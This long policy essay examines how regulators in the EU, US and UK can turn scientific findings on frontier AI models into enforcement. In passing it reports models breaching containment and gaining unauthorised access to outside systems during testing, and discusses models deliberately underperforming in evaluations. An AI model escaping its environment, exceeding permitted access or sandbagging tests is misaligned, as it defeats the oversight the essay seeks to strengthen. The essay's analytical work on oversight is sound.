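The best-known departure concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The company ran two trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When the remaining data came in, one trial showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

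In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA's own statistical reviewer also opposed approval, while its clinical reviewers were more favourable.

The FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2021. It reasoned that the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. But at the November meeting, an FDA official had told the committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for benefit to patients. The committee had therefore never voted on the argument the FDA used to justify approval, and three of its members resigned after the decision.

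In July the FDA narrowed the recommended use to patients with mild disease, and its acting commissioner asked for an independent investigation of the agency's contacts with Biogen. The EMA's committee recommended refusal in December. In April 2022 Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, which left the drug with almost no market. Congressional investigators later that year called the approval process "rife with irregularities". Congress also gave the FDA clearer power to require that a follow-up trial be under way before accelerated approval. In January 2024 Biogen said it would abandon the drug and end the follow-up trial, but not for reasons of safety or effectiveness.

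The FDA had some basis for its reasoning about amyloid. Lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, slowed patients' decline by 27% in a large trial published in 2022. But that does not show that aducanumab works, and the trial that might have settled the question never finished.

The written opinions in this case let outsiders see that the committee and the statistician had disagreed with the decision, and that the FDA had changed its argument, though they did not prevent a questionable approval. An AI enforcer could make the same mistake if it asked an institute whether a model had a dangerous ability, then argued that the model's safeguards were inadequate. If the legal argument changes, the enforcer should go back to the experts with the new question.

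### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

A drug company has to prove its case before it can sell a drug. According to a Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the FDA must refuse approval, or withdraw an existing one, if substantial evidence is lacking. An AI enforcer usually acts after the company has released its model, and has to prove a violation itself. If experts are evenly divided on whether a drug works, the company loses, whereas the AI enforcer will probably lose if they are evenly divided on whether a model's safeguards fail.

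This is the biggest obstacle to copying drug law. An enforcer that adopted the FDA's high standard of evidence would make its own job harder, because that standard would now protect the company. The FDA also adjusts the standard to the consequences of a mistake. In its official notice of the June draft, it says it may accept somewhat more uncertainty about a drug in critical settings, given the risk of delaying an effective treatment.

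Legislators could give AI companies part of the burden without requiring approval before release. A law could list the features of an adequate capability evaluation, as the drug rules do for trials: a named model version, a positive control, a stated level of elicitation effort, and complete logs. Companies would have to run such an evaluation and keep the records. An enforcer would then need to prove only that a required feature was missing, which a lawyer could often do from the documents. The EU's AI Act already does part of this by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations, but it has no such list.

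### When the product keeps changing

An approved drug remains the same molecule, and the company needs permission for important changes but does not always have to repeat the main trials. For a new dose or form, it may be enough to show that the body absorbs and processes the drug similarly. After a minor update, an AI developer could likewise run a short set of tests to show that the new version behaves like the old one. This would not work for a model that the developer advertises as more capable, because that model is meant to behave differently.

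Since 2022, the FDA has been able to handle changing software in medical devices by approving a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results would be acceptable. Changes that stay within the plan do not need a new application. A similar plan for AI models could cover new tools, longer running times and routine retraining, but not abilities the developer did not expect.

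### Should evaluators register their tests in advance?

A developer that can choose which results to report can easily stay below a capability threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% on a set of 40 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 55%. A single run has about a 21% chance of scoring below the threshold. If the developer does five independent runs and reports only the lowest, the chance rises to about 70%. If an evaluator must register the number of runs, the model version, the scoring rule and the threshold beforehand, and then report every run, the evaluator cannot select results unnoticed.

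Registration would also help an enforcer that has no specialists, because a lawyer can compare the plan with the report and ask about each difference without knowing whether the plan was any good. Registration would protect the enforcer too, because a company could not easily claim that the evaluator had moved the threshold after seeing the results.

The main objection is that a fixed plan only covers the abilities its writers thought of. A marking scheme written months in advance might miss something as new as the tools the models built in AISI's Zero Energy test. Models may also improve so fast that a registered test is too easy by the time anyone runs it. And if the developer sees the plan, it can train the model to do well or badly on those tasks.

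Drug regulators have partial answers to the first two problems. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* advise companies that expect to deviate from a later-stage protocol to build the alternatives into it from the start, such as an early switch of treatment for patients who do not respond. An AI protocol could similarly say that if the model solves more than 80% of the tasks, the testers will move to a harder set. Drug companies also explore in small early trials, then test what they found in larger ones with a fixed plan. The evaluator could address the third problem by leaving the plan with an outside party and showing it to the developer only after the test.

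How much registration matters also depends on the claim. If a red-teamer gets a model to break into a hardened browser, the logs show that the model can do it, whether or not anyone planned the attempt. Drug regulators likewise act on serious side effects that no protocol mentioned. Registration matters much more for a success rate, a comparison between two groups, or a claim that an ability is absent, because an evaluator can easily change these results by choosing what to count. An enforcer could reasonably require registration for those claims and let testers explore freely for the rest, as long as testers report which findings came from the registered plan.

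## The European route from scientific alert to fine

The EU's AI Act separates scientific advice from legal decisions, much as European drug law does. A panel of independent scientists can warn that a general-purpose AI model is dangerous. Only the European Commission, acting mainly through its AI Office, can fine the developer or order it to address the danger.

| Step | Who decides | What they have to show | Scientific or legal judgement |
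|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | A majority of the panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level | Scientific |
| Information request | The Commission | It needs the information to check compliance | Legal |
| Evaluation of the model | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board of member states' representatives | The company's information is not enough, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Legal decision to test, scientific result |
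| Order to reduce a risk | The Commission | The evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Both |
| Interim measures | The Commission | Urgency, a risk of serious damage, and signs of an infringement | Mainly legal |
| Fine | The Commission | An infringement, committed intentionally or negligently | Legal |

The Commission can also start without an alert, from its own questions or from a complaint by a company that builds products on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how such companies can report a suspected infringement.

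### How the panel raises an alert

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* limits the panel to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission has recruited all 60. During their terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

*Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the panel to issue a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

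Suppose a panel member reads AISI's report on the Zero Energy test and worries that criminals could use the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra against European hospitals. The member would also want evidence about that version, but suspicion is enough for an alert, and the panel does not have to show that OpenAI broke any rule.

Any panel member can start preparing an alert. More than half of the panel, or at least 31 of its 60 members, must then vote for it.

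The panel may first need information that only the company has. The rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a task, can ask the AI Office to obtain it if at least a third of the panel agrees. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. If the company provides it, only the rapporteur and up to two colleagues may see it. The other members would have to vote on the alert without seeing it, so they would depend on a good summary.

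The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when that information arrives, so the decision could take much longer. Two weeks should still be enough in most cases, because the first action may be just a letter with questions. If the Office decides to act, a rapporteur and two contributors advise the Commission on the measures.

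The panel's scientific judgement does not bind the AI Office, which can close the alert. The 2025 regulation does not expressly require the Office to give reasons for closing one, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for information or expert help. In drug regulation, by contrast, the Commission must explain in detail why it departs from the scientific committee's opinion. A short written explanation for each closed alert would make it easier to tell whether the Office doubted the science or accepted it but decided not to act for another reason. The Office could do this without a change in the law.

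### When a national authority asks for help

National market surveillance authorities can ask the panel for help through the AI Office. The request must concern the authority's work under the AI Act, so an agency investigating only under consumer law cannot use this route. The request must also state its purpose and explain why the help is necessary and proportionate.

The AI Office decides within two weeks, with the same pause if it needs more information. It can refuse if the request is not necessary and proportionate, which it judges partly by the panel's capacity and whether all member states would still have effective access to experts. It could therefore refuse an authority with a good case because the panel is busy. If the Office agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. With three experts on each task and no expert on two tasks at once, the panel could handle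 20 tasks at a time, fewer than one for each of the 27 member states.

An authority without specialists may find it hard to explain exactly what expertise it lacks. It could say which decision it has to make and which technical question stands in the way. For example:

> We must decide by March whether to order a shop to withdraw its AI assistant. According to a test report, the assistant reveals customers' addresses in 4% of conversations. Nobody here can judge whether the test resembles normal use. We ask for an expert opinion on that question only.

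This hypothetical request is narrow enough that it would be hard to refuse as disproportionate. The authority would still have to decide whether revealing the addresses broke the law.

### Questions, then access to the model

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains responsible for any mistakes.

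If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert, without first showing that the company's answers fell short. Article 92 mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes further. It allows the Commission to ask for:

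- the model's weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run a copy;
- the computers that host the model;
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs;
- any level of access that the company's own employees have.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and each decision has to specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the list in the draft "clearly disproportionate" and wanted the Commission to prefer API access. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supported the list on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, arguing that evaluators with only an API might not detect a model that deliberately underperforms. Uuk's argument is stronger when evaluators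 are testing for dangerous capabilities, since they are more likely to miss them with shallow access. But CCIA Europe has a fair point about security, because a stolen copy of the weights could do more harm than the risk under investigation. The Commission could reduce that danger by testing the model on the company's premises.

Uuk also asked for an explicit right to test a version without safeguards. The Commission did not include one, but it required access to be free of constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation. The Commission could argue that a model's refusal of every dangerous request is such a constraint. Without that reading, the EU might be unable to repeat a test like Zero Energy if the company objected.

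The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record the evaluation, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Uuk welcomed this power because a company that watched the tests could adjust the model's behaviour. CCIA Europe objected that the logs help companies meet their security duties. Switching them off also removes a record the company could later use to check the finding, so the evaluators would need to keep complete logs of their own.

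### Choosing outside evaluators

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It can find them through an open call, which may produce a standing list, or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission looks at whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers earlier appointments and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. For example, METR, which worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, could still be eligible to test a Claude model for the Commission, but would presumably have to declare that work.

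Uuk proposed a stricter rule that would take effect in August 2028. Until then, experts could come straight from AI companies, because few other people have the skills. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert, and the Commission would consider any ties from the previous three years to the company under evaluation. The Commission kept its flexible test. That seems reasonable while the field is so small, but officials must decide case by case how much a past contract matters, and the company can dispute each decision.

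Appointing panel members as evaluators presents another difficulty, because someone who voted for an alert could later test whether it was right, and would have some reason to hope that it was. CCIA Europe raised a similar concern, but the Commission kept the option of appointing panel members. The 2025 regulation requires the Commission to check whether an appointment would affect a member's current work for the panel, and to reassign that work if necessary. This protects the panel's work but does not guarantee that the evaluator has no prior opinion of the model. The Commission could avoid the problem by choosing evaluators who had not worked on the alert or voted for it.

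The AI Office is separately developing a way to score the outside evaluators that companies hire. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The criteria cover an evaluator's skills and its independence from the company's financial, managerial and operational influence. A published score would help a non-specialist judge how far to trust the tests an evaluator runs for a company.

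### Orders to reduce a risk

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider. The first is compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. The second is action to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The third is restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

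The first kind of measure in Article 93 does not cover the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which are in Article 55. To require mitigation under Article 93, the Commission therefore has to evaluate the model first, and its case depends on the quality of that evaluation. Experts can judge whether the evidence substantiates a concern, but the Commission has to decide whether the concern is serious enough to justify an order, because that depends partly on how much risk Europe should accept.

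Oddly, Article 93 sets no comparable condition for a recall, which is usually the harsher measure. All three kinds of measure must be "necessary and appropriate", but the Commission would be wise to support a recall with an evaluation too.

During a structured dialogue with the AI Office, a company can also offer to fix the problem. The Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies can offer commitments to settle a case without a finding of infringement. A precise commitment, such as "No customer gets more than 20 cyber requests a day without an identity check", would be much easier to enforce than a general duty to mitigate risk.

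The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. A dangerous test result could establish the urgency, but the Commission would still need signs that the company had broken a rule.

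CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act gives the Commission no power to impose interim measures on models, that an implementing regulation cannot add one, and that companies would have no right to a hearing first. The Commission kept the power and did not add a hearing. A recital (an explanatory passage) of the Act, reproduced by Springlex, does give providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. That regulation normally guarantees a hearing but exempts urgent cases, so the recital would not help a company much in an emergency. The objection about the Commission's power is one only a court can settle, but it is stronger, because the articles that authorise the 2026 regulation mention evaluations and procedural safeguards but not interim measures.

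### From preliminary findings to a fine

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The company has at least 21 days to reply and can write up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. If it needs more time, it can request an extension before the deadline passes.

The company also gains access to the Commission's file once it has the preliminary findings. It receives every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts normally see the whole file without redactions, but may not share its contents with the company. If the evaluators' logs are in the file, these experts could discover a fault like the router error in AISI's test. They cannot see the internal documents or correspondence of the Commission or the scientific panel. An evaluator should therefore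 put the test conditions in the report rather than in an email to the AI Office.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the company made. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

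The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information, gives misleading answers, denies access to a model or ignores a requested measure. Christoph describes a lower limit of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit. These procedural cases may suit an enforcer with few specialists, because a lawyer can often prove from the correspondence alone that a company missed a deadline or left out a document.

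A fine for failing to assess a risk properly would be harder to justify. In the Astra example, scientists could say whether the public version can attack a hospital network and which tests would have revealed this before release. The Commission would then have to decide whether the Act required OpenAI to run those tests and whether OpenAI was at least negligent in not running them. A scientist who says the company "should have known" mixes the scientific question with the legal one. The scientist can instead report that three published methods would have found the ability and that each takes about a week, leaving the legal conclusion to the Commission.

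The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts this period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. The Commission should therefore secure a copy of the model and the logs early.

### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published its draft of the 2026 regulation in March and adopted the final version in July. Critics raised several points about procedure, in addition to the disputes over access, logging and interim measures.

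| Criticism of the draft | Who made it | What the final regulation provides |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days is too short to answer preliminary findings | CCIA Europe, which wanted four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Complex cases may need more than 50 pages | CCIA Europe | No exception to the limit |
| Companies cannot object to an evaluator | CCIA Europe | They can submit reasoned observations |
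| Evaluators do not have to declare conflicts of interest | Uuk | They must make a declaration |
| The Commission should remove evaluators who lose their independence | Uuk | It may end their appointment |
| Interim measures should remain available after proceedings open | Uuk | Available only before proceedings open |
| The identity of complainants needs protection | Uuk | No specific protection |
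| The public should see a summary of evaluation results | Uuk | No duty to publish one |
| The rules refer to periodic penalties but do not explain them | Uuk | Still no grounds, procedure or maximum |

Companies gained some procedural rights, but the Commission kept nearly all the powers they had objected to. Uuk won stronger checks on evaluators but little more openness. The lack of protection for complainants could reduce complaints, since a small company may depend on the developer it wants to report. The limit on interim measures may matter sooner. On a plain reading, the Commission can no longer use this emergency power against a company once it opens a formal case, and must then rely on Article 93.

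### The first requests

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. In these talks, the AI Office asks a provider how it assesses and reduces risks, and suggests improvements. The Commission said it would continue the dialogues after gaining its enforcement powers in August 2026, and would use those powers if the dialogues were not enough.

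On 24 August, the AI Office sent out requests titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received requests. Asking so many companies at once lets the AI Office compare their answers, which helps staff who cannot easily tell whether a single answer is good.

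The panel, which the Commission had appointed in June, held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The incidents included the attack on Hugging Face and Claude's unauthorised access to outside systems. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews.

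The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices. Completeness matters because Anthropic's first search of its own records had missed an incident. If a company now leaves one out, intentionally or negligently, it could be fined for the omission.

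The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert, so the panel's first known contribution to a case was to help the AI Office ask better questions. This may prove to be one of its most useful roles, because it needs no majority vote and brings in scientific expertise before the lawyers have settled on a theory of the case.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

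The largest obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, because both sets of incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. Arguing that it does would probably be harder for the unreleased OpenAI model than for one already on sale. The panel can explain how the models escaped and whether better precautions would have stopped them, but the Commission has to decide whether the exemption applies.

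Even if proceedings open soon, a fine may come much later. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of the main duties taking effect, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

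## The American and British routes

The American and British testing institutes can tell other parts of government what they find, but no law specifies who must receive a finding or what the recipient must do with it. In the EU, by contrast, the scientific panel has a set procedure for warning the AI Office, which then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

### The US testing centre in 2026

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has lost two directors this year. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says observers attribute this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna (2026), in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, asked why the White House had "ousted" both directors. But Axios'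 *Scoop* (2026) describes Fall's departure as a resignation, and quotes a Commerce official who said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the post was still vacant and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was filling in.

In June, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the centre was expected to keep testing models internally.

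The pause was narrower than some coverage suggests. NIST lists several publications that the centre has released since ABC News wrote in November that it had stopped publishing its research. They include advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Since June the centre has also published work on three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), but NIST lists no evaluation of an American model from that period. A lawyer in California therefore cannot read the centre's opinion of GPT-6 Astra, whose developer the state is suing.

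Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wanted the centre to publish again. He argued in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe models. The officials who ordered the pause worried that advanced models could be misused for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to withhold an attack method, but a weaker reason to withhold the conclusion. The centre could report which model it tested, under what conditions and how well the model did, without explaining how to repeat the attack.

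### Where decisions are made in Washington

The new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), moved much of the work on cyber capabilities to other agencies. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, among other bodies.

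Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered and give officials early access to the model, but both steps are voluntary. By its own terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. So the government may learn that a model is dangerous without gaining any new power to stop its release. Because the tests are classified, a state attorney general or a consumer agency may never see the results. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention state enforcers.

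The federal government does have some older powers, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used in June to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its results had little influence. The outcome depended more on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Two of them, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

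Amazon raised its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models with Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A company with a serious finding could reasonably go to whichever official it thinks will listen, but that official may not know how to judge the finding, and there may be no record of who assessed it or why the government acted. In August a group of senators asked the administration what process and standards it used to limit access to advanced models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office called for a framework that is "public, durable, and technically grounded".

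Some reporting gives the centre a larger role. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* describes it as a key hub for assessing threats and says the White House had elevated its work on judging which models are a step change in ability. This is compatible with Transformer's account, since officials may value the centre's measurements and still decide on other grounds. Outsiders cannot tell how much the measurements mattered because there is no published opinion to compare with the decision, as there is in European drug regulation.

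### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. ABC News, which carried the story, quoted critics who feared the government might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

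Both effects are possible. A finding that nobody senior reads is not much use, and the centre has had trouble getting officials to read its findings. But the informality is a problem whichever side is right. If the White House asks for a change to a draft by telephone, an enforcer who later relies on the report cannot find out the original wording. As a simple safeguard, the centre could sign and date its technical opinion before sending it to anyone, and keep that version. Political officials could then disagree with the opinion but not change it unnoticed.

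Several bills in Congress would give the centre firmer standing. The AI Security and Innovation Act, as described by Transformer, would write the centre's role into law and commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST. A longer draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the centre license private bodies to audit models. Companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. In July, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported two more proposals. One would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for security audits by Commerce Department-accredited auditors. The other would let federal authorities halt AI models.

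Giving the centre a role in law would protect it from sudden reorganisation but would not by itself connect it to an enforcer. For that, Congress would have to name the body that receives a serious finding and give that body a deadline to reply.

### What the states receive

California divides the work between two offices. Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes. The largest developers also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The attorney general, who enforces the law, receives reports from company whistleblowers.

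The two offices can share what they receive, but the law does not require them to. They "may" pass incident reports to appropriate state agencies, and must weigh the risks to trade secrets and security when they do. The public cannot get the reports through a records request. An emergency official who decides that a report describes no emergency could therefore file it without sharing it, although a lawyer might have noticed that it contradicts the company's framework. The attorney general can act without such a report, as in the Hugging Face case, but that attack was already public knowledge.

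Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They say California's early choices, including how it sorts incident information, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They also want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

An office could sort the reports by who can act on them. If harm is ongoing, the office should first call the developer and the likely victims. If a report conflicts with something the company has promised or published, the office should send a copy to the attorney general the same day, even if nobody was hurt. If it describes an unfamiliar ability, the office should ask an outside evaluator whether other models have it too. A single report may need all three steps. An official with no technical training can check for conflicts by comparing the report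 with the company's framework, provided someone keeps a list of what each company has promised.

The Office of Emergency Services has at least gained some expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another co-writer, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has gone to OpenAI. Few people specialize in this field, and an agency that hires one may later find that person working for the other side in a case.

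New York has put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will receive incident reports from 1 January 2027, and large developers can already register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general brings any court case. A financial supervisor may have few machine-learning engineers, but it has long examined companies that know far more about their products than it does. It is used to asking for a firm's own risk models and checking whether managers followed them.

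A company could give quite different accounts of the same event under New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline. After three days, it may know only that a model reached an outside system, but after two weeks it should also know how. An enforcer should read the early report as a record of what staff knew at the time and not treat an honest gap as concealment. If the later report omits a fact from the first, the enforcer should ask why.

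An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. California requires companies to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but does not require them to use any.

An annual audit should suit questions about procedure, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework. It is poorly suited to catching a dangerous ability in time, because a developer may release several models between audits. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to be lenient, because they may hope to be hired again the next year.

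### The FTC asks for the records itself

The Federal Trade Commission began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 without waiting for an institute to send it a finding. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

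In consumer cases, the FTC can require a company to hand over documents, answer written questions, write a report or send someone to testify. It does not have to prove a violation first. A company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel a demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

These powers let regulators obtain evidence that evaluators often cannot get or publish. For example, an FTC lawyer could use METR's table of the Anthropic evidence it could not discuss as a list of what to request. The lawyer could also ask for the test results behind a public claim, staff emails about those results, and the date when each executive learned of an incident.

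The difficulty comes when the records arrive. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts to look for incidents in its own tests, and an agency with few specialists could not read a small fraction of them. It would do better to ask for a list. For example:

> For each time in 2026 that one of your models reached a computer system outside its intended test environment, state the date, the model version, the system it reached, how you found out, and when you told the system's owner.

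A lawyer can check the answer against public reports. The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic a similar question, so the companies also have a reason to give consistent answers. An FTC investigator might not be allowed to see the European reply, but the companies' lawyers cannot be sure of that.

Consumer law limits the investigation, since a company that was candid about a dangerous model may not have deceived anyone. Public promises give the agency more grounds to act. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and ABC News notes that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. If a company falsely advertised that it was keeping a promise in the pact, the FTC might have a case even though the pact is voluntary.

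### How AISI's findings travel in Britain

AISI is not a regulator either, but it is better connected than its American counterpart. Transformer reports that AISI feeds its work into regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the government chose a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as AISI's interim director.

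The developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the American centre. AISI may be better at finding them, or the American centre's findings may stay private, which would fit the June pause. Either way, a British finding is more likely to appear in a document that an enforcer can read.

A finding's path to a British regulator is less certain. AISI has no statutory duty to send findings to the existing regulators that handle most AI matters, and those regulators have no duty to answer. Personal links help, but they can be lost when people change jobs.

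A financial regulator would also have to work out what the finding means for the firms it supervises. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. For the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank of England), which supervise banks and insurers, the result is evidence about a threat to those firms. Neither regulator supervises Anthropic, and nothing in the test suggested that a bank had done anything wrong.

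Supervisors can use the test conditions to decide what to ask banks. The simulated network had known weaknesses, so a supervisor could ask how long each bank leaves a serious flaw unfixed. The model started with access to the network, so the supervisor could ask how far an intruder could get from one ordinary employee's computer. Nobody was defending the network, so the supervisor could also ask who at the bank would notice an attack overnight. The bank's security staff can answer these questions, and the supervisor does not have to decide whether AISI properly elicited the model's capabilities.

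British financial regulators can demand such answers from the firms they supervise. They can also require a firm to have an outside expert, called a skilled person, report on a problem the regulator chooses, usually at the firm's expense. This lets a regulator that is short of specialists get expert analysis. These powers do not normally extend to the AI developer, though the Treasury can bring a technology supplier under financial supervision if enough of the sector depends on it.

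Another regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, could pursue the developer under consumer law. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide such cases itself and fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Like the FTC, it would need to find a misleading statement or another unfair practice. An AISI result that contradicted a company's advertising would be good initial evidence of a misleading statement.

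### How long a warning lasts

Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, but financial supervisors had more to worry about than someone stealing it or getting round the restrictions. By July, four publicly released closed models had also completed The Last Ones, and so had Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download.

In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 and 7 for the best closed models. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved attacking a component of the Chrome browser, it never took full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

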